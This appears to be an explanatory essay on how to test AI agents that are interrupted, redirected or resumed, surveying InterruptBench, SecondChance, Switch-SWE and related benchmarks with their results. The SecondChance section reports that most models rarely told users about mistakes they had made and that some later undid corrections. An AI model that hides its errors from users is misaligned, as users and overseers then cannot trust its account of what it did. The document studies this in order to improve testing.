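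Few developers will do that many runs with a live model, and they may not need to. A mistake in ordinary code, such as reading the wrong checkpoint, will usually appear the first time the tester triggers it. Repetition matters more for failures that depend on chance, such as a model rewording its request or two processes colliding. If a collision causes a second payment in one in 50 simultaneous resumes, ten runs have only an 18% chance of revealing it, while 150 have a 95% chance. I expect most of the value to come from repeating the payment cases, but even a step that looks harmless is worth testing more than once.

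A failure raises the number of runs required. With one failure, the tester needs about 470 runs in total to keep the upper limit at 1%. If the developer fixes the fault, the count should start again, because the earlier runs tested different code.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Xu recorded 7,513 trials on each platform, but the trials reused 96 model responses from 24 constructed cases. When replies were lost or delayed, the full system repeated fewer actions than the naive version. A test that treated each trial as independent gave a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹ that so large a difference would arise by chance. When the same trials were grouped by case, eight cases favoured the full system and four were tied. As an illustration, Xu calculated a probability of 0.008 from those eight cases, or about 0.10 after allowing for 13 comparisons.

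Similarly, 300 clean bookings of one flight show that the agent handles that booking reliably. To support a broader claim, the tester has to vary the airline, the wording of Alice's request and the way the service reports errors.

### InterruptBench: changing the request

Zou and colleagues built InterruptBench to test how web agents respond when a user changes a request. It uses 165 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each request to omit a detail, introduce a mistake or add an extra condition. It then wrote a message for the user to send later, correcting the request. The new request and the message together mean the same as the original task, so the benchmark can still use the original answer for scoring.

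Each test proceeds as follows:

1. The agent works on the altered request to the end, and the researchers count its actions.
2. They replay the run up to 60% of that number and insert the user's message.
3. The agent continues from the same web page, with its progress intact.
4. The researchers score both runs against what the user finally wanted.

Their counts give these success rates, with the rate for agents that never received the message in brackets:

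| Model | Detail added | Mistake revised | Condition retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

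The bracketed rates show how often the agent succeeds when it misses the message. To measure how much the interruption itself lowers the success rate, the researchers would need to compare the interrupted agent with one that had the full request from the start. They intended every message to change the right answer, but Opus completed 50 of the 165 retraction tasks without the message, so many of the retractions probably made little difference.

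Agents that succeeded usually did so soon after the user's message. When the message added a detail, Opus completed about 50% of the tasks within ten further actions and 55% within thirty, so giving a failing agent more time helped very little.

In one failed run, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user asked it to start from Randyland instead. It acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the map's "From" field, then reported the difference in times for the wrong route. In a successful run, the agent edited the field and recalculated both routes before answering.

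Messages that added details affected the length of the models' output more than the number of actions they took. The average number of actions changed by less than one for every model, while Haiku's output rose from 3,896 to 5,595 tokens and Opus's from 1,635 to 1,773. For most models, output grew most on tasks they failed both with and without the message. Revisions and retractions often saved effort. When a condition was retracted, Opus took about eight fewer actions than when it never learned that the condition no longer applied.

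Zou and colleagues also sent up to three messages during a task, each with information the agent needed:

| Model | No messages | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5% | 21% | 36% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 15% | 33% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 19% | 33% | 39% |
| Qwen3 | 4% | 12% | 19% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5% | 12% | 21% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3% | 12% | 13% | 14% |

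Each message supplied more of the task, so some improvement was almost guaranteed and doesn't mean that interrupting an agent more often makes it better. DeepSeek gained nothing from the third message, possibly because the message interfered with what the agent had already taken in.

The effect of timing is less clear. When the message came 80% of the way through the run instead of 20%, Opus improved from 47% to 57%, while Sonnet fell from 47% to 42%. I wouldn't put much weight on Zou and colleagues' conclusion that smaller models handle late messages worse, because their table gives Haiku and DeepSeek identical results on every website at three of the four positions, which looks like a copying error.

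InterruptBench sends the agent a message but never suspends it, so the agent has no other task in between and no saved state to restore. The six models tested also date from 2025, so today's would probably score higher. Newer benchmarks of redirection include *DynaRev* (2026), which tests web agents whose users revise their goals, and *IHBench* (Smola, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which tests voice agents whose users interrupt them mid-sentence during jobs such as scheduling a medical appointment. As the *IHBench* conversations grew longer, the performance of closed-weight models declined about 3.3 times more slowly than that of open-weight models.

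### SecondChance: resuming just after an error

SecondChance, released in November 2026, tests what an agent does when its saved state already contains a mistake. To find realistic mistakes, Dokme and colleagues had ten models make 4,568 attempts at tasks in customer service, everyday apps and other simulated settings. A program flagged changes that departed from the expected solution, and the researchers selected 129 mistakes whose surrounding state they could restore exactly.

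Across the 5,760 continuations, the resuming model received anything from no help to a repair plan. In most of them, it continued from another model's history, as a replacement agent might after a crash.

Before testing any model, the researchers checked whether each error could be repaired. They repaired 57 errors, proved that 15 could not be repaired, and left 57 as unknown. In one of the 15 impossible cases, the user had asked an agent to add a stock to a watchlist, but the agent placed an order to buy it. The trading system could cancel the order but not remove it from the records. Without this check, a tester might blame the resuming agent for failing to do something impossible.

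For a full recovery, the agent had to correct the error, finish the task without damaging anything else and, in the customer-service tasks, tell the user about the mistake. Llama-3.3-70B corrected ten customer-service errors with a repair plan but left the user's request unfinished every time, so none counted as a full recovery.

Models differed most in whether they admitted the error. In customer-service tasks with a known repair, GPT-6.1-sol admitted the error to the user in 74% of runs without a plan, while no other model did so in more than 6%. With a plan, gpt-oss-20b admitted the error in 61% of these tasks but corrected it in none of them.

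In one environment, agents later undid the correction in 13 of the 84 runs where they had corrected an error with a plan. When the harness made the correction, agents still undid it at least once in 20 of 180 runs. A tester should therefore inspect the state both just after the correction and at the end of the task.

SecondChance tests resumption, but not whether an agent can stop safely or return from other work. It also tests agents only on bad checkpoints, so its low scores don't measure how often agents fail when they resume from sound ones.

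### Switching tasks and coming back

The closest test of suspending a task, doing other work and resuming comes from Chang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Switch-SWE*. It contains 200 programming tasks, each split into several requests based on real bug reports and code reviews. In one session, the agent receives all the requests for a task in order. In the matched session, it also works on four other unfinished tasks in the same software project:

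1. The agent starts task A.
2. It receives requests for tasks B, C, D and E.
3. It returns to A for the next request, then leaves it again.
4. It eventually finishes A and submits the code.

Every task has its own folder, so the unfinished code is intact when the agent returns, but all five tasks share one conversation. Only the code for A counts towards the score. Seven current agents achieved these success rates:

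| Model | Uninterrupted | With switching | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.5% | 41.5% | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5% | 38.0% | 14.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 49.0% | 43.0% | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 48.0% | 34.5% | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.5% | 31.5% | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 41.0% | 28.0% | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 29.5% | 23.0% | 6.5 |

The average gap was 11.5 points. All seven agents did worse with switching, which is good evidence of a real effect, but the ranking is less certain. GLM-5.3's gap, for example, is a net 12 tasks out of 200. Part of the gap may come from the test's limits, because each session allowed only three continuations after a timeout, and sessions with five tasks had more chances to use them up.

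The gap averaged 8.1 points when the other tasks involved code in the same directory as A, and 14.9 when they didn't. Work in the same directory may leave useful information in the conversation, but the two groups contained different tasks, so Chang and colleagues can't establish what caused the difference.

Returning to a task also used more tokens. With switching, Claude Opus 5 used 5.3 million tokens on A after the first request, compared with 3.1 million for the whole uninterrupted session. The number of model calls was similar (73 against 65), so much of the increase probably came from rereading the other tasks' history.

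Some agents mixed up the tasks or lost track of earlier requirements. One planned to collect changes from all five folders when it should have submitted only one. Chang and colleagues therefore built an add-on that selects the parts of the conversation relevant to the current task and keeps a short record of its requirements, progress and pending work. It had the following effect on success with switching:

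| Model | No add-on | Selected history | Selected history and task record |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 31.5% | 42.5% | 47.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 43.0% | 46.5% | 48.5% |

With the full add-on, both models did about as well as in uninterrupted sessions. At least for these two models, the main difficulty seems to have been finding the right information in a crowded conversation. The same team built the test and the add-on, and tried the add-on in only one harness, so it may help less on other tests or in other harnesses.

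Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, also found that a structured record helps. They gave six models another agent's unfinished work, along with either the end of that agent's conversation or a structured record of the same length. Across 739 tasks, GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 52% with the record, 45% with the end of the conversation, and 58% with the full history. Kimi K2 met every requirement more often with the record, but its average score fell, so developers should test a record with the model that will use it.

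Agents do worse when they work on several tasks at once. *AOS-Bench* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to 20 tasks that arrived while others were unfinished. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.5% when it did the tasks separately and 62.5% when they overlapped, and the other four systems lost 16 to 23 points. Much of the loss came from tasks that agents never started or didn't finish in time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never started 48% of them.

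### Covering the whole cycle

The tests cover different parts of interruption and resumption:

| Test | How the task stops | Other work in between | How the agent returns | Checks for repeated effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36-case plan | Crash | None | A new process restores the record | Yes |
| InterruptBench | It doesn't stop | None | Not tested | No |
| SecondChance | The test restores a state after an error | None | The test starts it | Only through errors left in the state |
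| Switch-SWE | A request for another task arrives | Four programming tasks | A message names the task | No |
| Li and colleagues | Another model takes over | None | The test starts it | In the tool-use tasks |
| PM-Bench | The agent saves a task for later | Everyday activities | The agent has to remember | It counts actions taken at the wrong time |

Good scores on all of them still wouldn't show that an agent can handle Alice's trip, because problems can arise from the combination. For example, an agent might remember the trip when the laptop arrives but restore a record that doesn't show the flight payment.

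A fuller test could have Alice interrupt the trip after step 3 and send the agent to buy a laptop. The simulated clock would then advance three weeks, the travel budget would fall, and the harness would restart. The laptop's delivery notice would arrive together with an unrelated request. The agent should return to the trip without a reminder, leave the flight payment alone, and notice that the old hotel no longer fits the budget.

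For comparison, another copy of the agent would continue from step 3 with the same reduced budget but without the unrelated laptop request, the delay or the restart. If only the interrupted agent failed, the tester could remove these three from its run one at a time to find the cause.
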